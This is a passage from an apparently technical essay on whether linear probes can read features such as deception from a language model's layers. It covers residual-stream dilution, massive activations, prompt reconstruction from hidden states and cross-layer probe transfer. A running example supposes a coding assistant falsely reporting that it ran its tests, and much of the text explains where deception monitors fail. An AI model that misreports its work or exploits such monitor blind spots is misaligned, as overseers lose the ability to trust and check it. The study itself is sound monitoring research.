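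Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, attribute the weakness of late layers to the growth of the stream. For a block that adds f(N(h)) to the stream, where N is the normalisation, the sensitivity of the output to the input is

∂(output)/∂h = I + f′(N(h)) · N′(h).

The identity matrix I represents the unchanged copy. N divides by the size of h, so N′ shrinks as h grows. Unless f′ grows to compensate, I dominates and the block passes its input on almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues' proof assumes random, independent weights. Trained layers can compensate with larger weights, as GPT-2 XL's seem to, but most training includes weight decay, which penalises large weights.

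Sun and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models and retested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing one of the later layers, particularly beyond the 18th, usually lowered the score only slightly. In BERT-Large, which normalises the residual stream itself, removing late layers hurt performance most.

The curse of depth mostly helps monitoring, because a layer that hardly changes the residual stream can't do much damage to the features in it. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced each layer of a trained 32-layer model in turn with the best-fitting linear map. For 14 of the 32 layers, this raised the loss by no more than 10%. If such a layer were an invertible linear map, everything that a linear probe could read before it would remain linearly readable after it.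 But the loss and MMLU scores are coarse measures, so a layer could remove a faint trace of deception without visibly affecting either.

Norm growth may not be the whole explanation. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) argues that many layers do similar work and reduce error by averaging, as an ensemble of models would. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds that larger models make effective use of about the same share of their layers as smaller ones, and that neither harder tasks nor training for long reasoning increases that share. When Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, layers at the same relative depth matched best.

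If larger models spread similar computation over more layers, each layer should dilute earlier content less. The 16-layer span in GPT-2 XL is a third of the model's depth, and that fraction may be a better guess for other models than the number of layers. None of these works measured this directly.

### Would fixing the growth preserve early signals?

Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input at layer l by 1/√l. This also slows dilution, at least in a toy case where each layer's output shrinks by the same factor and is at right angles to the stream. If the embedding and every unscaled output have length 1, the embedding's norm after 32 layers is 44% of the stream's, compared with 17% without the scaling.

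Other fixes make late layers more useful but can make early features fade faster. Figliolia and Millidge store the norm separately and let each layer mainly rotate the vector, so that late layers have as much influence as early ones. A rotation of 17 degrees towards new content leaves 96% of the old component, the same share that remains when a layer adds enough content at right angles to increase the norm by 4.5%. If every layer rotated the vector this much, early content would keep halving every 16 layers even though the norm no longer grew. With plain √L growth, each layer dilutes the stream less than the one before.

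Researchers also disagree about whether the fixes improve the use of depth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling did not improve the use of late layers in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. On one reasoning task, the standard model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while accuracy kept rising from layer to layer, up to the last, in models that started shallow and gained layers during training.

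In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) reject the premise that the residual stream's growth is a defect. In 16 trained models, they found that the learned scale in the normalisation before the MLP tends to grow with depth, and they interpret this growth as a code for the layer's position. Their design widens the stream further, and its loss kept falling almost steadily up to 512 layers, while models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. But a larger learned scale doesn't undo dilution, because it mostly amplifies old and new content alike. None of these works tested whether a probe can read early features across more layers.

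### One enormous token

The growth rates above exclude the first token of the input, whose norm jumps in the early layers of many models. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, report increases by factors of 1,000 to 10,000. Researchers call the huge vector entries that cause this jump "massive activations". Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace them in Qwen3-4B to the MLP of layer 7 and the normalisation before it. After that layer, the first token's vector keeps almost the same length and direction through the middle layers, whatever the input.

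This one vector can make the whole set of token vectors look compressed. Stack them as the rows of a matrix, and let M be the squared norm of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared norms of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the strongest single direction accounts for at least

M / (M + R)

of the matrix's total squared size. If the first vector has norm 1,000 and 1,000 other tokens have norm 1, that share is at least 99.9%. The matrix is then almost of rank one, even if the other 1,000 vectors are as varied as possible. In rank collapse, by contrast, the tokens really do become alike.

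The resulting dip in measured diversity in the middle layers is called a compression valley. To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP's output from the first token in Llama 3 8B. Their entropy measure, which is near zero when one direction dominates, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In the unmodified model, the valley closes towards the final layers, mainly because the other tokens' norms rise towards the first token's.

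Probes seem to miss little in the valley. On ordinary text classification tasks, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' linear probes did best between 25% and 75% of the model's depth, where the matrix looks most compressed. Some of the compression may be real and even helpful. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked only at the latest token's vector at each step of an answer, so the first token's enormous vector couldn't distort their measurement. They still found that the vectors varied along fewer dimensions in the middle layers.

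The same ablation in Llama 3 8B also removed the attention sinks. These are tokens, usually the first, that attract most of a head's attention although they carry little meaning. The vector that a head copies from the sink is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Attending to a sink therefore reduces how much a head averages the other tokens together, which should help them keep their own content.

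However, the enormous vector can cause trouble for mean-pooled probes, which average all token vectors before scoring. No experiment here tested this, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen. If the first vector has norm 1,000 and the others have norm 1, the first adds a vector of length 10 to the mean of a 100-token text, more than all the others combined can add. If all texts have the same length, this offset is nearly constant and the probe's constant b absorbs it. If text lengths vary, the offset varies too, falling to length 5 in a 200-token text.

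Suppose the deceptive examples in a training set are 200 tokens long and the honest ones are 100. The difference-of-means direction then points almost entirely along the first token's vector, and the resulting probe mostly measures text length. It might score very well on a test set with the same imbalance but fail in use. Logistic regression can learn to ignore that direction, but if length predicts the label in training, nothing in training pushes it to. The obvious remedy is to leave the first token, and any others with massive activations, out of the average. A probe on a single ordinary token doesn't have this problem.

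### Reading what one layer adds

Dilution comes from everything that accumulates in the stream, so one could instead train a probe on a single layer's update,

Δ(l) = h(l+1) − h(l).

Zhang and colleagues did this with sequences such as "cat dog dog cat", which follow the rule ABBA. They trained the probe to identify the rule in sequences made from one set of words and tested it on sequences made from another, so it couldn't rely on the words themselves. Accuracy was highest for updates from the middle layers. The visible word was harder to identify from updates at about the same depth.

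A layer's update contains the features that layer has just written, without the older content in the stream. Suppose the stream has a norm of 100 and a layer adds a vector of norm 30 at right angles. If noise is spread evenly and proportional to the norm, the noise in the update is about 3.5 times smaller than in the new stream. A newly written feature with d' = 0.5 in the stream (AUROC 0.64) would then have d' = 1.7 in the update (AUROC 0.89). Zhang and colleagues didn't compare probes on updates with probes on the stream, so the size of the gain in real models remains open.

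A layer's update doesn't contain a feature from twenty layers earlier unless that layer writes it again. The drop in word identity in the middle layers' updates therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the word, which may still be in the accumulated stream. A monitor that has to detect a feature regardless of which layer wrote it works better on the accumulated stream. Updates are more useful for finding the layer that computes the feature, and so for deciding where to place the monitor.

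## Information that is present but cannot be read linearly

Dilution and erasure weaken a feature along one direction, but the layer's activations may still determine the feature's value in some other way. A trained language model rarely loses information about its input outright. More often, the information takes a form that a linear probe can't use.

### What the data processing inequality limits

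Information theory measures how much a vector X reveals about a label Y by their mutual information,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing X, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a label that is "yes" half the time, I(X; Y) is 1 bit if X determines the label and 0 if X is unrelated to it. The data processing inequality, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it, guarantees that I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function t. Computation can't create information.

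Each layer is such a function of the vectors before it. Taken together, the vectors S(l) of all tokens after layer l can therefore only keep or lose information about a label:

I(S(l+1); Y) ≤ I(S(l); Y).

This limit doesn't apply to the vector of a single token, because attention brings in information from other tokens. The vector at the colon before an answer contains 0 bits about the question at layer 0, but after one attention layer it can contain everything that the vectors up to the colon held before. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the estimated information content at a fixed token position was higher in deeper layers. In those layers, it also kept growing over more preceding tokens before it levelled off.

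Probes usually read one token, and attention can move information to that token from earlier ones. A probe's performance can therefore rise from chance to 0.95 across layers without violating the data processing inequality. A fall in performance doesn't show that the model has lost the feature, since other tokens may still carry it.

### Do different prompts ever produce the same vector?

The inequality allows information loss but doesn't imply that any occurs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that information about the prompt is almost never lost. In a transformer that generates text, different prompts lead to different final-layer vectors at the last token, with probability one over the random initial weights.

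The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning a power series describes it around every point. Common activation functions such as GELU meet this condition, but rounding doesn't.

The proof uses the squared distance D(θ) between the last vectors of two different prompts, as a function of all the weights θ. D is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Such a set is like a thin curve on a sheet of paper, which a random point has no chance of hitting. D isn't zero everywhere, because some choice of weights makes an attention head copy the token where the prompts first differ. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so random initial weights give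 every pair different last vectors. Training preserves this, because a gradient step can't map a region of positive volume in weight space onto a set of measure zero.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to each layer separately. At a given layer, either some pair of prompts has the same last vector whatever the weights are, or almost all weights give every prompt a different last vector. The first case holds at the embedding, where all prompts that end in the same token share a last vector. It also holds at every layer in models that encode position only in the attention scores, such as Llama, if nothing precedes the text. A one-token prompt and a prompt that repeats that token then have the same last vector, because any average of identical vectors is that same vector. The start-of-text marker that is normally added prevents this.

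Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models, counting two vectors as colliding if they were within 0.000001 of each other. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions at any layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. In a harder test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This produced more than 343 billion pairs per model, and none collided.

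Von Strauss saw the same growth in distances in Llama 3 and Qwen models, but it came mostly from the growing norm. Relative to the typical norm at each layer, the smallest separations stayed roughly constant, so the growing distances don't mean that prompts become easier to tell apart.

### Reconstructing the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues turned their theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, which reconstructs a prompt from the vectors of all its tokens at one layer. Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the first token's vector depends on that token alone. SIPIT tries entries of the vocabulary until one reproduces that vector, keeps it, and continues with the second token. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order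 took more than an hour.

This is easier than recovering a whole prompt from the last vector alone, because only one token is unknown at each step. The theorem implies that the harder task is possible in principle, but this work does not include an efficient method for it.

The theorem also does not account for the finite precision with which computers store numbers. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so for prompts longer than roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, and some prompts must produce the same vector. Most of these prompts are gibberish, though, and a monitor usually needs to recover only one bit.

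In practice, rounding has to be coarse before it causes collisions. Von Strauss found none after rounding the activations to 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Longer prompts brought the hardest pairs closer to colliding. Rounding the weights does less damage because it changes the network slightly but doesn't directly merge any vectors. With 4-bit weights, Nikolaou and colleagues still found no collisions, and SIPIT recovered every test prompt. However, the proof that training preserves separation doesn't cover low-precision updates or gradient clipping, which are both common.

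Later work shows that a method can fail to recover information that is present in the hidden states. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) searched for an embedding that reproduces each final-layer vector in GPT-2, and chose a token only at the end. This recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With twice as many search steps and up to 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000, the rate rose to 97.5%. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in a test set. The vectors therefore still identified the text, and most of the errors came from the search.

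The theorem does not cover steered models. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), SIPIT failed at the first token for every model and prompt after a steering vector changed the activations. The changed activations were far from those of any natural input.

Exact loss of information therefore rarely limits a monitor. But injectivity doesn't help a monitor much either, since it also holds for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about deception. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. This is true of the prompt, but someone who reconstructs the prompt from layer 30 still has to work out whether the model is about to lie, and is no better off than someone who read the prompt directly.

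### What a limited reader can extract

Xu and colleagues defined a measure of information for readers with limited abilities. Choose a family V of predictors that the reader may use, such as all logistic regression probes. Each predictor f assigns probabilities to the labels given an input x. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family achieves:

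H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)].

Usable information is the reduction in loss that comes from seeing X,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X),

where ∅ means that the reader gets no input. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it measures how linearly readable a feature is.

Computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text. A reader who can't break the code gets almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this increase doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the computation only makes existing information easier to use. Encrypting a plain message makes its information harder to use. A transformer layer can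 have either effect, so linear readability may rise or fall with depth while mutual information stays the same.

### The exclusive-or example

In the earlier example, a coding assistant may or may not have run its tests. Let a be 1 if it ran them and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if it is about to answer "yes" and 0 if it is about to answer "no". The answer is false exactly when a and b differ, so its falsity is their exclusive-or. Suppose the residual stream stores each bit in its own entry without noise, and all four combinations are equally common. The two entries together then determine whether the answer is false, so the mutual information between the pair of entries and the answer's falsity is 1 bit.

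| a (ran tests) | b (answers "yes") | Answer false? | Score of a linear probe | Score after a layer adds c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ | 0 |

A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b plus a constant, which the table omits because it doesn't affect the ranking. AUROC compares each false answer with each true one, for four comparisons in total. The score w₁ is higher than 0 only if w₁ is positive, and w₂ is higher than w₁ + w₂ only if w₁ is negative. The probe therefore ranks exactly one of these two pairs correctly, or ties both if w₁ is zero. The same argument applies to w₂ and the other two comparisons, so every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, and the usable information is 0 bits. Accuracy can hide this failure, because a probe that flags everything except the top row classifies three of the four cases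 correctly.

An MLP neuron can compute c = max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and the layer can write c to a third entry. The score a + b − 2c is then 1 for false answers and 0 for true ones, as the last column shows. The AUROC rises to 1.0 and the usable information to 1 bit. If a later layer subtracts c from that entry, the AUROC falls back to 0.5, although a and b are still in the stream and the mutual information has not changed.

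A poor training set can hide this problem. If the assistant ran no tests in the training examples, a is always 0 and b alone identifies the lies. A probe on b then reaches an AUROC of 1.0 before any layer has computed the exclusive-or. In sessions where the tests did run, the same probe flags every truthful "yes" and misses every false "no".

Trained models seem to compute many such combinations, including some with no obvious use. In Llama 2 13B, a linear probe at layer 14 could detect almost perfectly whether a statement met exactly one of two conditions (their exclusive-or): beginning with "Alice:" or containing the word "not". In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, the probe's accuracy didn't exceed 75%, the most it could reach without the exclusive-or. The finding covers only a few pairs of features, so it doesn't establish that a model will compute the particular combination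 a monitor needs.

A small neural network used as the probe could compute the exclusive-or itself. But its designer doesn't know which directions to combine, and a 4,096-entry vector has about 8.4 million pairs of entries. Xu and colleagues' bound on the error in estimating usable information from data grows with the complexity of the family V of allowed predictors. A more powerful probe can extract more information, but it needs more labelled examples, and reliable examples of deception are hard to get.

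### What becomes harder to read with depth

*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) measured how much usable information about the given context Llama models hold across their layers. The amount rose over a stretch of intermediate layers and then levelled off or fell, so it was generally higher in intermediate layers than in the final one.

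One feature of a word can become harder to read linearly in later layers while another stays readable. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models to identify a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probes identified the base form with 0.8 to 1.0 accuracy in early layers, and accuracy declined with depth in every group of models. The sharpest drop was in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25. In English, accuracy for inflection stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0 at all depths.

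The comparison isn't entirely fair, because there are far more base forms than inflections. Li and Subramani also trained control probes after giving each word form a random label, and for base forms these did about as well as the real probes. So the high accuracy on base forms in early layers shows that a probe can recognise individual words, but not that the model groups "walk" with "walked". For inflection, the real probes beat the controls by 0.4 to 0.6.

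In GPT-2, one of the models in this comparison, SIPIT can recover the exact words from the final layer, so only a probe's ability to read the information fades. SIPIT succeeds because it uses the model's weights and reruns the model on each candidate, which makes it far more powerful than a linear probe. Small neural probes did only slightly better than linear ones on base forms, and much of their advantage seems to have come from memorising the training data.

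Li and Subramani also compared the residual stream with the outputs of attention heads. In the middle layers, accuracy for a word's base form was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 on attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream. Inflection was easy to read from both, but accuracy was still higher on the residual stream.

A later layer may have gained some information even when probe accuracy falls. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a method that Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021 to separate this gain from the loss. They trained one probe on the embedding alone and another on the embedding together with a deeper layer, and took the difference in performance as what the deeper layer adds. Comparing a probe on the embedding with a probe on the deeper layer alone penalises the deeper layer for dropping word identity, even if it has gained information from context. The combined probes showed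 that deeper layers add more than the separate probes had suggested.

Meaning may become easier to separate from wording only late in the model. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found clean separation by meaning only in later layers, after the compressed layers at 40–60% of depth. So a deception probe in the middle of a model may respond partly to words that are common in deceptive training examples.

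### What survives to the output

Information that a model doesn't need for its answer can stay readable to the end. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. They then trained linear probes to predict other facts about the image from the residual stream at its best layer, the provisional next-token scores that the tuned lens computes from each layer's vector, and the model's final scores, or logits.

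The table gives the accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B. The tuned-lens column uses two tokens' scores at every layer, and the rightmost column uses the same number of values from the final scores only.

| Fact about the image | Chance | Stream | Tuned lens | Two final scores | Many final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Size of the object | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
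| Whether a person is present | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The final scores for "yes" and "no" reveal almost nothing beyond the answer, but a few dozen more scores reveal a great deal, including whether a photograph contains a person when the question was about something else. Every final score is a linear function of the normalised final vector, so a linear probe on the scores is also a linear probe on that vector. The object's colour must therefore still be linearly readable at the last layer. Fedzechkina and colleagues confirm this directly, finding that probes worked best at an intermediate layer but typically about as well at the last.

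These results make it more plausible that the coding assistant's final vector still contains something about the lie, even though the model only has to output "yes". But colour and size are visible in the image, whereas the model has to infer that its answer contradicts its record. Some of this information is also available without access to the residual stream, so a probe is worth using only if it adds something to signals such as the model's confidence in its answer. Whether it does depends on architecture and training.

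A model can also give the wrong answer when the right one is linearly readable from its final vector. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assigned a word to one key and a different word to another, with filler text in between, and asked for the first key's word. With 256 filler tokens after each assignment, the model was right in 20% of trials. When it chose a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. The unembedding is also a linear map, but it turned the same vector into the wrong word because the information about the right one had too little influence on the output.

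The probe's 74% accuracy was the best of four settings. With 512 filler tokens, its accuracy was 39%. In a variant where the same key received several words in turn and the question asked for the first word, accuracy was 35% with 256 filler tokens and 12% with 512.

The probe's success also depended heavily on depth. In the setting where it reached 74% at the final layer, it was at chance on the embedding, where the last token's vector can't depend on the earlier assignment. Halfway through the model, it reached only 8%. Injectivity implies that the last token's vector at that point already determined the right word in principle, but a linear monitor placed there would still have missed it almost every time.

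## How long one direction keeps its meaning across layers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained a new probe at every layer. A probe trained at only one layer can also fail at other layers because the direction that carries a feature can change even while the feature stays readable.

Suppose the mean activations for deceptive and honest inputs differ by 1 along a unit vector v at layer 10. Later layers then encode the same information along a perpendicular unit vector u, with a gap of 3. The difference of means changes from v to v + 3u. The cosine similarity between them is 1/√10, or about 0.32, so the direction has turned by about 72 degrees. But the gap along v is still 1, so a probe trained along v at layer 10 works as well as before unless the noise along v has grown. If a later layer also cancels the gap along v, that probe drops to chance, although a retrained probe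 would detect the gap of 3 along u.

### Comparing directions and testing transfer

The quickest way to measure such a change is to train a probe at each of two layers and compute the cosine similarity of their weights. In a stream with 5,376 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude, so even 0.3 is far above chance, though it can still be too low for a monitor. If the noise is equally large in every direction, using a probe at an angle θ to the best direction multiplies d' by cos θ. The table assumes that a retrained probe would reach d' = 3.

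| Cosine with the best direction | d' | AUROC | Positives caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.96 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 8% |

Real noise is uneven, so the cosine between two probes can be low when both work and high when one barely works. If two entries of the stream hold copies of a feature, one probe may use the first and another the second, and both work even though their cosine is 0. Conversely, probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have a cosine of 0.995. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first entry and 100 in the second, and the first probe has d' = 2, the second has a d' of only about 0.2.

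Cross-layer transfer is a more direct test, in which a probe trained on one layer is applied to the activations of another and scored. The usual scores, AUROC and correlation, don't depend on a threshold, so a probe may transfer with an AUROC of 0.98 and still flag every input, or none, at the threshold set on its original layer.

### A direction that settles halfway through the model

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. They had the model choose between two tasks at a time, recorded its choices, and scored how strongly it prefers each task. They then trained a linear probe at each of 20 layers between 2 and 59 to predict these scores from the activation at the token that ends the user's message.

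Probes could predict preference from almost every layer. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was already about 0.6 at layer 2, peaked at 0.825 at layer 32 and then declined slowly. The direction of the probes changed much more. Probes from layers 2 to 17 formed one loosely aligned group and probes from layers 29 to 59 formed another, nearly at right angles to the first. Within the later group, cosines were at least 0.5 between any two layers and at least 0.8 between neighbouring ones. From about layer 26 onwards, a probe from any layer predicted well at any other layer in that range, but probes moved between the early and late halves of the model did poorly.

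A cosine of 0.8 is close to the highest one could expect. When Gilg and colleagues retrained the probe at the same layer without one of their five task sources, its cosine with the original was between 0.71 and 0.96. The late direction also doesn't seem to drift far. The sampled layers are about three apart, so layer 59 is roughly ten steps after layer 29. If each step turned the direction at random, with a cosine of 0.8 between neighboring samples, the cosine between layers 29 and 59 would be about 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11. The measured cosine is at least 0.5, so the turns are either smaller than that or stay around a common axis.

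Gilg and colleagues conclude that preference has a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. But the late family covers only about half the layers, and the early probes may detect something else that helps predict preference, such as a task's topic. An experiment at layer 32 makes this plausible. They removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe predicted preferences almost as well for the same mix of topics but much worse for a topic missing from its training data. Several directions can therefore predict the same label, and a low cosine between the probes at layers 10 and 40 may mean that they detect different properties.

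### Matching features without labels

A probe finds one direction for each label that researchers choose. A sparse autoencoder looks for many directions at once, without labels. It assumes that a model represents more features than its stream has dimensions, in overlapping directions, and that only a few are active at a time. It computes

z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec,

where σ sets low values to zero and z is much longer than h. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Ideally, each entry then responds to one recognisable thing, such as a name, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in the residual stream. Researchers use a language model to write a short description of each feature from the text that activates it.

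Separately trained autoencoders have their features in arbitrary order, so feature 512 at layer 19 may correspond to feature 9,001 at layer 20. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) pairs the features of two layers one to one, minimizing the total squared distance between the weights of paired features. It first rescales each direction by the feature's activation threshold, because these thresholds grow with the norm of the residual stream.

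A language model was asked whether the descriptions of matched features in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, meant the same thing. Almost none did in the first ten layers or so, but the share rose after that. The low early share may be partly due to the autoencoders, since the number of features active at once varies widely between the early layers. Matched early features still tended to activate together to some extent. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites this work for the claim that most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged, which fits the later layers better than the early ones.

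*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) finds that many features pass unchanged from one layer to the next. Others are new and behave roughly like a logical AND or OR of earlier features, and some become more specialised in later layers.

### Persistence over one layer and over the whole depth

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted how many features have a match in the next layer, meaning a direction with a cosine of at least 0.3. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, 87% of the features at layer 0 had no match at layer 1. Only 16% of the features at layer 1 had no match at layer 2, and at later steps 60–70% of features had a match. In Gemma-2-2B, 83% of features had no match at the first step, 52% had none at the second, and less than 5% had none at each later step.

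Cho and colleagues tested whether a persistent direction also keeps its meaning by comparing the descriptions of matched features in GPT-2 Small. The similarity was 0.68 for the most persistent pairs and 0.16 for the least persistent. In Gemma-2-2B, the values were 0.61 and 0.32. The most persistent pairs were mostly features for proper names, such as "Cruz" or "Matt", which had the same description at layers 5 and 6.

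This comparison probably favours name features. For features that respond to a single word, 64% of the descriptions contain that word, compared with 8% for other features, so two descriptions of a name feature can easily match. Two descriptions of a more abstract feature, such as deception, could use different words even if the feature hasn't changed. Less meaning may therefore be lost than the value of 0.16 suggests.

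Small losses at each layer compound, so the persistence of names can be consistent with Li and Subramani's finding that a word's base form becomes harder to read over the whole depth of the model. If 65% of features survive each step, only about 1% survive ten steps. At 95% per step, 60% survive ten steps and 29% survive 24. These figures assume that every feature is equally likely to survive. If some are much more stable than others, more features will last than these figures suggest.

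The most persistent pairs are also a small selection. By Cho and colleagues' strict test, GPT-2 Small has 331 single-word features at layer 0 but only two each at layers 5 and 6. A few names can keep a stable direction while most words lose theirs, and Li and Subramani's probes had to distinguish all the words.

### Geometric Evolution Maps

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, tracked 17 broader concepts, including urgency, negation and deception, through 29 models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each concept, Henry used about 250 pairs of passages, one that expresses the concept and one meant not to, and computed the difference-of-means direction at every layer. The separation between the two sets of passages rises and falls with depth, and Henry divided the layers into regions at its low points. On average, a concept had 2.2 regions per model.

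The direction turned substantially between the first and last layers of a region, with a mean cosine of 0.285. Two estimates from separate halves of the data at the same layer agreed at 0.97, so noise probably explains little of the change. But Henry made that check where the separation was clearest, and estimates at the start of a region are noisier. Henry also ignored the sign of the cosine, so a complete reversal would count as no change, even though it would make a fixed probe rank deceptive inputs below honest ones.

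The first layer after a region is the "handoff" layer, where Henry considers the direction settled. For each concept's highest-scoring region, the handoff came at a mean depth fraction of 0.78 and a median of 0.94. These figures are late partly because a concept's last region always ends at the final layer, and that layer is then also counted as the handoff. Where there was a later layer, the settled direction had a mean cosine similarity of 0.83 with the direction at the next layer. Henry did not measure whether the settled direction lasts to the output.

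The handoff layer does not seem to be a special place to read a concept. Removing the concept's direction at the handoff layers reduced the final separation more than removing it at other layers of similar depth in only 263 of 493 cases, which is no better than chance. The first version of the paper reported a large advantage, but its control removed the direction at only one layer, while the handoff test usually removed it at several. Removal at the handoff layers also had a larger effect than removal at the layers of peak separation in 341 of 493 cases, but the handoff is never earlier than the peak, and a later intervention leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept.

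The method also fails in some models. In GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, removing the direction often increased the separation. In the very small Pythia-70M, the handoff layer did worse than the peak for most concepts even though directions turned a lot, which Henry concedes is evidence against the method. In Gemma-2-2B, the direction was too noisy to track. Henry models the cosine between two estimates of the same direction, each from n pairs, as

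1 / (1 + c/n),

with c around 49 for Gemma-2-2B and 3.3 for GPT-2. With 250 pairs, the cosine in Gemma-2-2B would be only 0.84 even if the direction had not changed at all. Henry estimates that deception and three other concepts would need roughly 1,300 to 1,500 pairs each in this model.

Difference-of-means did worst on deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation, several of which matter for safety. Henry compared it with logistic regression at the same layer in six models. Logistic regression stayed close to perfect on threat severity, causation and authorisation, so the information was linearly readable but difference-of-means missed it. Both methods did worse than usual on deception, with an AUROC of 0.88 for difference-of-means and 0.976 for logistic regression.

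Henry suspects the deception data. Human raters judged only about 63% of the deception pairs valid, because many of the passages meant to lack deception expressed its opposite. The deception in the passages was also written by someone other than the model, so a direction that separates passages with deception from those without it may not show when the model itself is deceiving.

### Crosscoders

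Crosscoders avoid the need to match separate autoencoders. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them in what they call a preliminary note. A crosscoder takes the vectors from several layers as input and reconstructs all of them from one shared list of features:

z = σ(Σ W_enc(l) · h(l) + b)

ĥ(l) = W_dec(l) · z + b(l),

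where the sum runs over the layers. Each feature has a single activation but a separate direction at every layer, so it can rotate and still count as the same feature.

Standard crosscoders seem to find few features that span many layers. According to *fmxcoders*, the crosscoders' output weights are spread evenly across layers, but on average only one or two layers drive each feature's activation. The feature's directions at the other layers may only describe what tends to accompany it there. If a crosscoder feature has a direction at each of 20 layers, that is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the feature at all 20.

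### Moving a monitor to another layer

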